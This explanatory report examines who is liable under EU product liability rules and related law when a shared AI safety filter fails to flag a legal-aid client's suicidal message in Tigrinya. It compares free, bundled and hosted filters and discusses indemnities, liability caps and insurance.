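A UN agency has money, specialists and staff in many countries, which could help it supply shared components, but people harmed when a component fails might be unable to sue it. The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, adopted in 1946, protects the UN from lawsuits unless it waives this immunity. A US appeals court dismissed a lawsuit in 2016 because of this immunity, after Haitians sued over a cholera epidemic that they blamed on UN peacekeepers.

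If a UN agency supplied a faulty filter, neither an injured client nor the charity using the filter could generally sue the agency, because it has legal immunity. The client could still sue the charity, which has no such immunity. The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private disputes, and UN contracts often provide for arbitration. A charity should therefore secure an arbitration clause before it adopts the component. The clause would not help an injured client, who is not a party to the contract.

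### One faulty filter in three cases

Suppose a client of the legal-aid charity writes in Tigrinya that he plans to kill himself, and a filter fails to flag the message. The assistant replies with a list of forms. He attempts suicide that night and survives with lasting injuries. The charity works in an EU country, and everyone supplied their software after 9 December 2026.

| | Free download | Chatbot bought from a firm | Paid hosted filter |
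|---|---|---|---|
| How the charity gets the filter | A developer adds a nonprofit's free filter to the charity's own chatbot | A firm sells the charity a chatbot that contains the same free filter | The charity's own chatbot sends messages to a company's filter |
| Filter's supplier under the directive | Normally exempt | Normally exempt | Liable if the filter is defective |
| Chatbot's maker under the directive | The charity, if its service counts as commercial | The firm | The charity, if its service counts as commercial |
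| Who else could pay the charity's share | Probably nobody | The firm | The filter's supplier |

#### The free download

If the charity's work counts as commercial, the charity is liable as the chatbot's manufacturer, whether or not it was careless. It has no claim under the directive against the nonprofit that wrote the filter, and the software's licence very likely rules out a contract claim too. If the charity's work is not commercial, perhaps nobody is liable under the directive. The client could sue the charity for negligence under national law, but would have to show that the charity should have tested the filter in Tigrinya or had someone read the messages. When victims cannot hold anyone liable, a member state may compensate them from a special fund, but it does not have to.

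#### The chatbot bought from a firm

Here the client can sue a business. The firm is liable for the filter it built in, even though it did not write or pay for the filter. The charity could still face a negligence claim if it ignored warnings or left nobody on duty.

The charity should also be careful about how it uses its own name. An organisation that presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its name on the product can be treated as the manufacturer if it supplies the product commercially. If the firm's chatbot appears under the charity's logo alone, a client could argue that the charity is a manufacturer too. Naming the firm as well would weaken this argument and be more honest with clients.

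#### The paid hosted filter

The company that runs the filter cannot use the open-source exemption, because it charges. It is also liable for defects that its updates introduce, since it still controls the software. But the maker of a component is not liable if the fault lies in the design of the product around it, so the company would probably argue that the charity caused the failure. The charity might have sent the filter only the last message of a conversation, set the threshold too high or written a policy that left out common ways of expressing suicidal thoughts. The more a filter relies on the charity's own policy, the more likely this dispute becomes.

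#### Whether the filter caused the harm

In all three cases, the client has to link the missed message to his injuries. If the filter's alert would have gone to an inbox that nobody opened until Monday, the supplier could argue that the filter's failure made no difference. A referral that the software shows automatically does not depend on staff, so its absence may be easier to link to the harm. Even then, nobody can be sure that the client would have called the number.

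### What exempting suppliers does

The main argument for exempting suppliers of free components from liability is that they could not afford to pay the claims. Suppose fifty charities use the same filter, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a €500,000 claim over it. A liable supplier would face an expected cost of €25,000 a year, which would grow with every charity that adopted the filter. A volunteer or small nonprofit that earns nothing from the filter would have good reason to take it offline. The charities would then have to pay for a filter or go without one.

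But the exemption leaves the risk with the charity, which usually knows less about the filter than its author and cannot repair it, or with an injured client who cannot get compensation. It also gives the author one less reason to look for mistakes in Tigrinya before releasing a new version. Reputation and the wish to help still give a nonprofit reasons to be careful, but they don't provide the money for tests.

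Liability under the directive also depends on whether the supply is commercial, regardless of whether the supplier can afford to pay. This can produce odd results: a two-person firm that charges €20 a month to cover its server costs is liable for defects in its filter, while a large company that releases a model for free might be exempt.

A badly worded pooled funding agreement could make a nonprofit liable when a filter it supplies fails. If fifty charities each pay the nonprofit €2,000 a year for the right to use the filter, a court might decide that the nonprofit sells it. Donations towards upkeep, with the filter free to everyone, would look less like a sale. The charities should take advice before they set up such a fund.

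On balance, the exemption seems right for people who publish code or weights and do not run the service. Making them liable would remove useful tools and give victims little compensation, since most small nonprofits have little money to collect. But the exemption works only if an organisation with enough money takes on the risk when the filter goes into use. That organisation could be a firm that sells the finished chatbot, a federation that runs the filter for its members or a donor that asks charities to automate.

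### What contracts and insurance can change

A charity could ask its supplier for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the charity's losses, including legal costs, from any claim that results from a fault in the filter. The indemnity should cover messages the filter fails to detect, not only matters such as copyright. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* suggests companies confirm that they are covered for detection failures, and Orrick recommends including the new legal duties in the supplier's contract.

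An indemnity is worth only as much as the supplier can pay. Suppliers also often cap their liability at a year's fees, which would be €600 for a charity that pays €50 a month. The cap does not reduce what the charity owes an injured client, but it may prevent the charity from recovering the money from the supplier. A large supplier is unlikely to raise the cap for one small customer, and it may also refuse the audit rights that SAFE AI recommends.

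Insurance can cover claims that the supplier won't. Baker Botts suggests checking technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that a technical product or service failed, and cyber insurance, which covers losses such as those from a data breach. Neither necessarily covers injury to a client or the $1,000 awards under state chatbot laws. A charity's ordinary liability insurance may cover injury but exclude claims involving AI, and Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that interest in such exclusions was growing. The charity should describe its chatbot to the insurer in writing and ask whether the policy covers a client who is harmed after a wrong answer or a missed message.

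A group of charities could buy insurance together. With the figures above, expected claims come to €500 a year for each charity, and the premium would also cover the insurer's costs and profit. But claims over a shared filter may arrive at once. If one update led to a €500,000 claim against each of five charities, the insurer would owe €2.5 million, a hundred times the cost of an average year. The insurer might charge extra for this risk or limit its total payout to the group. It might also ask the charities to delay updates and test them first, which would make such a year less likely.

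A small charity may do best to buy from a supplier that takes responsibility for a narrow, clearly described job. For example, a federation could run the filter, insure it and promise compensation if it fails to flag the kinds of Tigrinya messages the federation has tested it on. The charity would remain responsible for its own legal information and for answering the alerts. The promise of compensation would cost money, and the federation could price it only if it knew how often the filter fails.
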